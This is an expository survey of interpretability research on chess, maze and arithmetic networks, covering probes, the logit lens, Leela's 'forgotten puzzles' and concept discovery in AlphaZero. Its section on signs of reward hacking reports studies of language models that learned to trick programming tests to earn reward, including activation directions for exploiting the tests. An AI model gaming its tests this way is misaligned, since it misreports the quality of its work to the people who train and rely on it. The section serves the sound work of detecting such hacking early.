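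The third test was a probe for the third move's destination. It gives each square $y$ a probability

$$P(y) \propto \exp\left(h_y^{\top} A\, h_{t}\right)$$

where $h_y$ is the list of activations for square $y$, $t$ is the first move's destination, and $A$ is a matrix of learned weights. The probe multiplies activations from two squares, so it is a little more flexible than a linear probe. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. That figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. In an ordinary position, there may be no single third move to predict.

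### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's destination also had a small effect, so Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about seven moves.

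Patching the third move's destination had the largest effect when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and the smallest when the third move recaptured on the square the reply had moved to. Patching the fifth move's destination produced the same order, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for moves at different distances.

Probes can decode information that the network doesn't seem to use, such as the opponent's replies. They accurately predicted where the replies would land, but when no other move landed on a reply's square, patching that square had almost no direct effect. Cruz notes that the network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching misses.

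Cruz also looked for positions with two plausible lines. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met the criteria, which included a probability of at least 30% for each of the two first moves. Patching the third move's destination in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz adds that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, but a network could contain an answer that it doesn't play in either case.

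### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), using a method called the logit lens. A logit is an option's raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The lens sends the activations from a middle layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a complete set of move probabilities for each layer.

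In Leela's network, each layer updates the activations $h$ twice, first with an attention step and then with a feed-forward step, which works on each square separately. Both updates have the form

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\left(\alpha h + f(h)\right)$$

where $f$ is the step's calculation, $\alpha$ is a constant and Norm rescales the result. To read a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set $f$ to zero in all later updates but kept the rescaling, because the output stage expects activations on that scale.

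The lens has no weights to fit and needs no labels, so it can't learn the answer by itself as a probe might. But the output stage was trained to read only the last layer, so it could produce nonsense from earlier ones. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play chess against one another. The layers' ratings rose with depth, as the table shows, so the readings are meaningful, though the early layers play weakly.

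The table also follows one puzzle in which Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Layers are numbered from 0, and layer 14 gives the network's actual output.

| Layer | Playing strength (Elo rating) | Winning capture on f1 | Queen retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 997 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 1,356 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 1,670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
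| 14 | 2,268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

At layer 12, the network ranks the winning move far above the others. Two layers later, its top choice is a retreat that leaves Black losing. Those two layers add about 900 points to the network's rating, so most of their changes must be improvements.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move was the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They started with difficult puzzles of the kind Jenner and colleagues had used, and kept those in which the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. Of these, 8,648 were forgotten, and the network solved 23,601.

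In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step displaced it.

Being the top choice at some layer is a lenient standard, because the correct move has a chance to qualify at every layer. Most of the winning moves are checks or captures, which early layers tend to favour anyway. In the table's example, the capture on f1 was already the top choice at layer 0, which look-ahead is unlikely to explain.

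Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead played a part. Patching indicated look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for that test. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

They then took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13, and removed the single link that Jenner and colleagues had found. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when they removed all the other links in the same head. Removing the single link together with a similar one in another head raised the figure to 44.4%. Information about the third move can travel by other routes, so the true share of puzzles in which the lead depended on look-ahead could be higher. But a simple bias toward checks and captures could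 still have put the right move on top in many puzzles.

### What the value output recognises

Leela's value output detects most of the wins in the forgotten puzzles only after the correct move has been made, which is too late to help the policy output choose that move. In the original position, the value output gives an average of 21.6% to a win and 36.3% to a loss. After the correct move, the average chance of a win is 75.6%. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues made this comparison by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so the 97.0% is not evidence that the network detected the win from the puzzle position.

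Tree search can find the correct move in these positions because it tries the moves out. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training teaches the policy output to match those visits, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The researchers conclude that the failure comes from the network and not from its training objective.

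### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, a habit that usually serves the network well but fails when the winning move is a sacrifice. They measured this with Stockfish 8's formulas, which also supplied concepts for the AlphaZero study. For a concept $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

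where $s$ is the position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the lens gives the move at that layer. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that raises king safety by 0.2 and 25% to one that lowers it by 0.4. Its preference for king safety is then 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

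To test whether this shift causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which direction in a layer's activations would most increase the final output's preference for a concept, and averaged it over ordinary positions. They then pushed the activations along that direction or against it. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the result for random directions. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

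This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had already found the win in each recovered puzzle, because steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering apparently makes the network play more boldly, and bold moves are right more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. At its most effective strength, steering solved 519 additional puzzles but failed on 129 that the network had solved before.

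Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues ran their interventions on only one, and they don't know how that network implements the preference for safety. The preference may also be useful, because the last layer helps the search find the correct move on puzzles that the network solves. It makes the search need more computation only on the forgotten puzzles.

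### Used but not displayed

A network can use a piece of information without its chosen move showing it, as in the puzzle in the table. When Sandmann and colleagues removed the look-ahead link there, the final probability of the winning capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the coming checkmate was therefore affecting the output, but not enough for the capture to beat the queen retreat, which had a probability of 37.0%. When an agent plays its top choice, we see only which influence was strongest, so we can't tell from a failed behavioural test whether the knowledge was missing, present but unused, or used and outweighed.

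The order of layers also doesn't show the order of learning. When the correct move appears at layer 12 and disappears at layer 14, both happen during a single calculation by one fully trained network. The look-ahead and the caution may have developed together during training, or either may have come first. An earlier version of Leela might have solved some of these puzzles and lost the ability as its preference for safety grew. Forgotten puzzles therefore don't establish a lead time. To measure one, researchers would have to apply the lens and the three look-ahead tests to a series of Leela's checkpoints.

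### A maze agent that walks past the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game, in which an agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, both places influence the agent's moves, and it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

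Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, similar to those in the Sokoban agent, that track where the cheese is even when the agent walks to the corner. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the agent went, so the network uses them. Decoding the cheese's location would not have been enough to show this, because the cheese is visible in the agent's input.

Testing only whether the agent reaches the cheese would have suggested that it can't locate the cheese. The failure has more to do with the agent's goal than with the information its network contains. It differs from Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the network computes a solution and then discards it, because a network can encode the cheese's location without encoding the route.

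### One network at many levels of skill

Maia-3 is a chess network that imitates human players, and one of its inputs is the rating of the player to imitate. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* compares the network's calculations at ratings from 700 to 2500. The weights are identical at every rating, so any difference must come from the input.

The study concentrates on forks, in this case moves that attack the king and queen at once. It removes each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and records how much the score of the fork changes. The average depth of the calculation is then

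$$D = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the layer of head $i$ and $m_i$ is the size of the change when that head is removed. If one head in layer 2 and one in layer 6 each change the score by 1, the average depth is 4. If the effect of the deeper head grows to 3, the average depth rises to 5.

Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 steps between ratings. The fork was the network's top choice at every rating in all the positions measured, so the network was playing the same move but calculating it differently.

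Most of the change came from heads in deeper layers contributing more. One head in layer 2 contributed roughly the same amount to forks at all ratings. For knight forks, the contributions of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four to eight times, and at the highest rating they accounted for 30% of the total. The head in layer 5 seems to detect squares from which a knight could attack two pieces.

Growing confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift, because the study also found it for blunders that leave a piece undefended. These moves became less likely as the rating rose, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Under a version of the logit lens, the fork also reached 75% of its final score later in the network at higher ratings.

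Maia-3's play at a low rating therefore doesn't show how well the network can play, since the same weights play much better when the input specifies a higher rating. But Maia-3 is not known to compute the right move and then play a different one, as Leela does. At low ratings its deeper heads contribute little, which suggests that the network does less of the calculation rather than completing it and discarding the result. Researchers could test this by taking positions in which Maia-3 finds a fork only at high ratings and probing the network for the fork at low ratings.

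## Do probes reveal a skill before behaviour does?

Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a finished network can contain more than its moves reveal. If that were also true during training, a probe could warn researchers that an agent was about to gain a skill. The length of the warning is the lead time:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{behaviour}} - t_{\text{probe}}$$

Here $t_{\text{probe}}$ is the first checkpoint at which a probe detects the concept, and $t_{\text{behaviour}}$ is the first at which the agent shows the skill in a behavioural test. The lead time is positive if the probe came first and negative if behaviour did.

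None of the main game studies found clear evidence that probes detect a skill before it appears in behaviour. Some studies of other networks did, but the length of the gap, and sometimes which came first, depended on how the researchers dated the skill's appearance in the probe and in behaviour.

### What a fair comparison needs

The probe and the behavioural test have to concern the same skill, ideally in the same situations. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well language models understand industrial machines, does this well. It trained probes on a frozen model's activations and then gave the model the same held-out items as questions. The model identified the type of fault by choosing from six lettered options. *FactoryBench* shuffled the letters for every item so that a habit of answering "A" would not be mistaken for knowledge.

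Checkpoints have to be much closer together than the delay researchers hope to measure between a probe detecting a skill and the agent showing it in play. Scores also fluctuate, so some researchers count a skill as present only if the score stays above a threshold for several checkpoints in a row.

Researchers should choose the thresholds before they see the curves. They should also count false alarms, where the probe detects a concept but the skill never follows.

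### How the threshold can decide the order

The scores below are invented. They show a probe's selectivity and an agent's pass rate on a matching behavioural test at six evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (points) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 38 | 40 |
| Pass rate (%) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 60 | 100 |

If onset means a gain of 5 points over the starting value, behaviour leads by two checkpoints, because the pass rate reaches this at checkpoint 2 and selectivity at checkpoint 4. If onset means half the final value, the probe leads by one checkpoint, because selectivity reaches 20 at checkpoint 4 and the pass rate doesn't reach 50 until checkpoint 5. If onset means the steepest rise, the two tie, because both scores rise fastest between checkpoints 4 and 5.

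The 5-point rule favours behaviour here because the two scores have different ranges. Five points is an eighth of the total rise in selectivity but only a twentieth of the rise in the pass rate. Using half the final value as the threshold corrects for this, but nobody knows the final value until training ends, so this threshold can't provide a warning during training.

The Hex study used a 5% gain as its threshold. Probe and behaviour scores both levelled off near the end of training, so a threshold close to their final values would probably have shown a much smaller lead for behaviour.

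### The game studies side by side

| Study | What the probes looked for | Behaviour measured | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, McGrath and colleagues | Material, threats and many other chess concepts | Opening moves, without search | Unclear, because many concepts and the openings changed in the same period |
| Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues | 200 facts about the state of the game | How often agents used tactics such as following a teammate | Unknown, because the tactics did not require the probed concepts |
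| Hex, Lovering and colleagues | Nine board patterns | Play in constructed positions, with search | Behaviour, for most patterns |
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | Where the agent and the boxes will go next | Extra levels solved after time to think | Neither, because they developed together |

Only the Hex study paired each concept it probed for with a behavioural test of that concept, and its agent was helped by a search that the probes could not read. The table is therefore weak evidence that behaviour generally comes first. It also does not support the idea that probes provide early warning in games.

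### Small networks that learn arithmetic

The most detailed evidence that probes can detect a skill before it appears in behaviour comes from networks that learn simple symbolic tasks. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that, and counted a task as learned when the network got at least half of its answers right at three checkpoints in a row.

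For the five smaller sizes, Billa also trained a linear probe for each task to predict the next character of the correct answer from the last layer's activations. The table shows the results at the middle of three difficulty levels for the network with 7.4 million parameters, at the last checkpoint before it learned each task.

| Task | Network: whole answers right | Probe: characters right |
|---|---|---|
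| Copy five digits | 0% | 76% |
| Reverse five digits | 0% | 70% |
| Sort five digits | 31% | 99% |
| Say which of two numbers is larger | 49% | 97% |
| Say whether a sum of bits is odd or even | 48% | 94% |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 29% | 80% |
| Find a remainder after division | 49% | 81% |
| Multiply a one-digit by a two-digit number | 48% | 81% |

The probe beat the network on every task, in this size and the other four. But Billa notes that the two columns measure different things, because the probe's score counts each correct character and the network's counts only complete answers. A probe that gets 76% of digits right would get all five right only about 25% of the time if its errors were independent. In the smallest network, the addition probe got 75% of the digits right, which on the same assumption corresponds to about 56% of two-digit sums and 42% of three-digit sums. The network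 itself was already getting 43% of its sums right.

The comparison and odd-or-even tasks are weaker evidence. Their answers are words such as LESS and ODD, and after the L of LESS, the remaining letters require no arithmetic. For the network with 25 million parameters, the last checkpoint before it learned the comparison task was the untrained network, where the probe already scored 97%. Billa attributes such scores to the probe's own capacity. The 50% criterion is also too low for these tasks, because a network that always answers ODD is right about half the time.

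Remainders are a fairer test, since about nine in ten answers have only one digit. The probe scored 81% on them and the network 49%, which is good evidence that the activations contained information the network could not put into its answers. In the smallest network, which has two layers, probe accuracy for sorting, addition and multiplication improved 3 to 11 times as much in the deeper layer as in the shallower one. This also suggests that the probes were not simply learning the tasks themselves. Still, the table covers only one checkpoint per task, so it shows a gap in accuracy but not how much earlier, if at all, the probes detected a skill.

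### Does the gap appear only on hard tasks?

Billa concludes that an early signal appears only when a task is hard for the model. This finding rests on a measure called RankMe, which uses no probe. RankMe estimates how many independent directions the activations use:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ as a share of the total. If two directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, RankMe is 2.

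In every network, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For addition, remainders and multiplication, all 54 combinations of task, network size and random seed reached the low point before the network learned the task. Larger networks learned the easy tasks during the fall, which left no time for a warning.

The perfect record is less impressive because RankMe reaches its low point early for every task, so the low point will precede any skill the network takes several thousand steps to learn. It doesn't indicate when the skill will arrive.

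Billa repeated the measurement on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the checkpoints. Billa found no early signal on seven fairly easy benchmarks. On a harder test of logical deduction, the model with 2.8 billion parameters got 0% right through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps, which apparently runs from the recovery of RankMe, around step 1,000, to the 24% score. The gap to the 50% score would be about 142,000 steps.

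The choice of threshold also mattered in the small networks. Billa tried dating a skill by the log-probability the network gave the correct answer instead of by the network's accuracy. In the network with 85 million parameters, RankMe changed before the skill's onset for none of the hard tasks when onset was set at a quarter of the total rise in log-probability. It changed first for 22% of them when onset was set at half the rise, 78% at three quarters and 100% at nine tenths. Billa prefers accuracy because networks typically got only 0–15% of answers right when log-probability had risen halfway.

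### A paired test of grammar

Wang and colleagues compared their probe for singular and plural verbs with behaviour in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The behavioural test measured how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a matching ungrammatical one. On a logarithmic time scale, the probe's selectivity rose most steeply at training step 297, and the model's score on the behavioural test did so at step 1,414.

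The probe therefore led the behavioural test by about 1,100 steps. Each checkpoint came at roughly twice the step number of the one before, so the lead spans only about two checkpoints, but it is too large to come from their spacing alone. The result covers one concept in one model. The two tests also used different sentences. The probe's sentences had one to four distracting nouns between subject and verb, while the behavioural test covered six kinds of agreement. A difference in difficulty could have lengthened or shortened the lead.

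### Skills hidden by memorised answers

The idea that a network can improve before its behaviour shows it draws heavily on research into delayed generalisation, or "grokking". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of all possible pairs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

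The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over five frequencies and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each. For 100 + 50, the sum is 150, and every cosine reaches its maximum at $c = 37$, because 150 − 37 is 113, a whole number of turns.

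Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for this method in earlier checkpoints. They removed the frequencies from the network's output and measured how much its error on the training pairs increased. At first the error hardly changed, because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies increased the error more and more, although the network's ordinary scores stayed flat. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly only after that, while the network was losing its memorised answers. Training penalises large weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

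This lead of thousands of passes is visible only in hindsight. Researchers could not have removed the five frequencies before analysing the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. It also describes later work that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising solution. That explanation correctly predicted that a network could lose its generalising solution after learning it.

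Probes can also detect a skill after behaviour has lost it. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image classifiers on data with some labels randomly changed. Such a network first gets better at classifying new images, then worse as it memorises the wrong labels. In most of the networks, the probes' accuracy rose along with the network's, so the probes did not reveal the skill before behaviour did. After the peak, the best probes lost less accuracy than the network and settled at a higher level.

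Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted the probes to the same corrupted data as the network, so the probes had no better labels. One probe represents each class by a single direction in the activations. When they copied those directions into the network's output weights, many networks classified new images better without further training. The last layer had kept useful information that the original output weights did not use. The exception was ResNet-18, the most modern network in the study, which the edit often made worse.

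The result also depended on the type of probe. When a standard linear probe was trained to reproduce the corrupted labels, its accuracy often fell along with the network's in at least one or two layers. Someone who used only that probe might have concluded that the knowledge was disappearing.

### Signs of reward hacking

Early warning would be especially useful for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing tests that it could trick. They found three directions in its activations, one for judging whether a program is correct, one for predicting whether the tests will accept it, and one for reasoning about how to exploit the tests. These became detectable at about steps 22, 43 and 96, and sustained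 hacking began near step 164. An honest programmer also needs the first two abilities, so only the third direction is specific to cheating, and it appeared about 68 steps before sustained hacking. But the directions were built from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, so they could not have provided a warning at step 96. Asking the model direct questions about sample programs revealed the same three abilities only four to seven steps later than probing its activations. Removing all three directions cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points but made ordinary failures more common.

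In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used pairs of everyday sentences to find a "shortcut" direction in a model before reinforcement learning, which avoided the problem of hindsight. During training, the score along this direction rose with the hacking rate, and it separated hacking attempts from others with an AUROC of 0.97. They did not measure whether the score rose before the hacking rate did. Any such warning also needs to be compared with forecasts made from behaviour alone. *SimHack* (2026), which simulates how a model's behaviour will change during training, predicts when hacking will begin with a median error of 11.3%.

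### Why the answers differ

The kind of concept explains much of the disagreement. Billa's probes and the grammar probe looked for the answer that the network was supposed to produce. A transformer's output layer computes a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, which is what a linear probe does. If $A(W)$ is the accuracy of an output layer with weights $W$, then

$$\max_W A(W) \ge A(W_{\text{network}})$$

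because the network's own weights are among those that the probe could have used. A well-fitted probe for the answer, read from the last layer, should therefore match or beat the network at every checkpoint. A small probing dataset or wrong labels can upset this in practice, but a tie or a lead for the probe is what we should expect even if the network is hiding nothing remarkable.

A probe for a feature of the input has no such guarantee. In Hex, an agent that blocks its opponent's winning move can pass a bridge test before its network represents bridges. Researchers would have to probe for the correct move to get the same guarantee in Hex.

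The probe also has help that the agent lacks. A chess probe learns from thousands of labels for concepts such as king safety or a pinned pawn, which AlphaZero never receives. Billa's networks were trained on correct answers, but they had to learn all the tasks with one set of output weights, while each probe specialised in one task. How early a probe detects a skill may therefore show how soon the skill could appear with some extra teaching, rather than how soon it will appear in ordinary training.

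Researchers could test this by freezing all of the agent except its policy output at each checkpoint, briefly training that output on the same labelled positions as the probe, and repeating the behavioural test. If the agent then passed, the earlier layers already held what the skill required, and only the output still had to learn to use it. Ketha and Ramaswamy's edit to the output weights is a simple version of this experiment.

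Search can make a skill appear in behaviour before a probe detects it, as in Hex, because it adds skill that the network doesn't have. Testing the policy output alone avoids this, but measuring what the whole agent can do still requires search, and a probe may then fail to detect a skill before the agent shows it.

### False alarms

Probes are of little use for predicting skills if most of the skills they detect never appear in the agent's behaviour. Suppose that probes for 30 skills pass their thresholds halfway through training, and the agent later shows 12 of those skills. The other 18 results, or 60%, were false positives. A study that examined only the 12 skills would report that the probes were right every time.

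Most studies of training have this weakness because they choose concepts that the finished network is likely to have learned. Billa's networks eventually learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size, so there was little opportunity for a false alarm. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters does provide a false alarm. Its RankMe for logical deduction fell and recovered much as it did in the larger model, but it never got more than 28% of the questions right, and its score later dropped to 4%.

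Probes can also indicate a skill that the model's behaviour does not show. In *FactoryBench*, a linear probe scored 0.83 at detecting machine faults, but the model's own answers scored well below that because it reported faults too readily. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) examines a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the model does, for geometric constraints in design sketches. Both studies used finished models, so the gap was not a brief stage before a skill appeared.

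Larger networks may make the problem worse. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that in one family of models, the probed properties were easier to decode from larger networks but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in their activations. If some of those properties are decodable only by accident, as in untrained networks, a fixed threshold will trigger more alarms as networks grow, even for properties that have little to do with the task.

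A control run can reveal some false alarms. Wu and Tang trained the same models without giving them access to the scoring code, which made the hack impossible, and the shortcut score stayed flat. Researchers could do the same in a game by changing the rules so that a concept no longer matters. For example, in a version of chess where capturing the king doesn't end the game, a rising probe score for king safety would not mean the agent was about to start protecting its king.

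An alarm can also correctly detect a skill that the model does not go on to use. After hacking had become common, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward that the model could not exploit. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers to direct questions still showed that it knew how to exploit the old tests. When they restored the old reward 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

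## Can concepts be found that nobody thought to name?

Probes need labels, so they can't by themselves reveal an ability that nobody expected. If AlphaZero had discovered an idea unknown to human players, the probes that McGrath and colleagues trained would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which is greatest in the later layers, where their probes revealed little.

To find concepts without labels, researchers have to look for patterns in the activations and then work out what the patterns mean. The Capture the Flag study used clustering for a similar purpose, but on recorded behaviour instead of activations.

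### Splitting the activations into factors

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt with non-negative matrix factorisation. The method looks for a small set of recurring patterns, called factors, in a block's activations and describes each square of the board as a sum of them:

$$Z \approx \Omega F$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the 256 activations for one square in one position, each row of $F$ is a factor, and $\Omega$ records how much of each factor a square contains. The method adds factors and never subtracts them, so the amounts can be drawn as shading on a chessboard.

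The researchers fitted 36 factors to each of the 20 blocks of a fully trained network, using 10,000 positions. They then used the shaded boards to try to work out what each of the 720 factors represented. One factor in the first block seemed to mark squares that a piece could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. This fits the network's design, because its layers combine information from neighbouring squares, so a long move takes several blocks to work out. A factor in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another factor appeared to mark good moves for the player, with dark shading on an undefended enemy queen.

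These interpretations came from people looking at pictures, and McGrath and colleagues say an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. A related analysis shows how a picture can mislead. They measured which pieces tended to be on the board when a given activation was high. One activation detected a pattern of pieces near the centre, but it also seemed to respond to rooks in the corners, because the pattern mostly occurs in the opening, when the rooks have not yet moved.

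Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. The number of factors may have been wrong, the activations for a square may no longer have described that square, or the factors may have been too complex to recognise. The method was therefore least useful in the layers where probing had also found little.

### Finding the reason for a plan

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the difference between the plans AlphaZero prefers and those it rejects. They described the method in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published a revised account in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

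To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, researchers compared the final network with a checkpoint from step 512,000 that was 75 rating points weaker. From 1,308 self-play games, they kept the 3,974 positions in which the two networks chose different moves. They then ran the tree search on each position and compared its chosen line with inferior lines it had also explored. An inferior line had to have a clearly lower value or clearly fewer visits, because otherwise the search might have chosen between the lines almost at random.

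A concept, in this method, is a list of weights $v$, one per activation in a layer, like the weights of a linear probe. The weighted sum should be higher along the chosen line than along the inferior ones:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } j$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the same for an inferior line that branches off at move $j$. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, favours concepts that use few activations. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. (As printed, the problem has a trivial solution in which every weight is zero, so the actual calculation must have excluded it, for example by requiring a minimum gap.)

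This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably. Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequalities held in 99% of new examples for the presence of a given type of piece, and in 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a strategic concept also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme. The researchers report this causal check only for the labelled concepts, not for the ones they discovered.

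### Teaching a concept to an earlier checkpoint

With 16,384 adjustable weights, some vector will nearly always satisfy a few dozen inequalities, so finding one is not yet evidence of a concept. Many such vectors will fit only the position they came from.

Schut and colleagues therefore keep a vector only if it picks out positions that can teach another network something. They collect positions in which the search's preferred line satisfies the vector's inequalities. Their "student" is the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They train it to imitate the final network's policy output on some of the positions and test it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

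For the plotted concepts, students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, a student chose the right move as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play. But the students also improved more on unrelated positions, so part of the benefit came from the positions being better training material in general. The test also doesn't show that a student already contained the concept before this training, since the training could change any part of its network.

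The other filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. They extracted the main directions in each set, $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$ and $u_i^{\text{human}}$, and measured how well $k$ directions from each could reproduce the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

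If the error is 0.40 with the human directions and 0.35 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.05. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every value of $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

A positive score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so we would expect directions from those games to reproduce them a little better even if the idea were not new. A familiar idea could also score as novel if AlphaZero uses it in kinds of positions that grandmasters seldom reach.

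### Four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the surviving concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first chose a move in about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried about four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

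| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of results. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

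It is less clear why the players improved. The study describes no control group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also note that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. This is quite plausible because the researchers kept only puzzles in which a very strong earlier checkpoint chose a different move. A player who noticed that the natural move was usually wrong could have improved without learning any particular concept. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and then taken a test on another. The experiment with student networks included a roughly similar comparison, using random positions as the alternative lesson.

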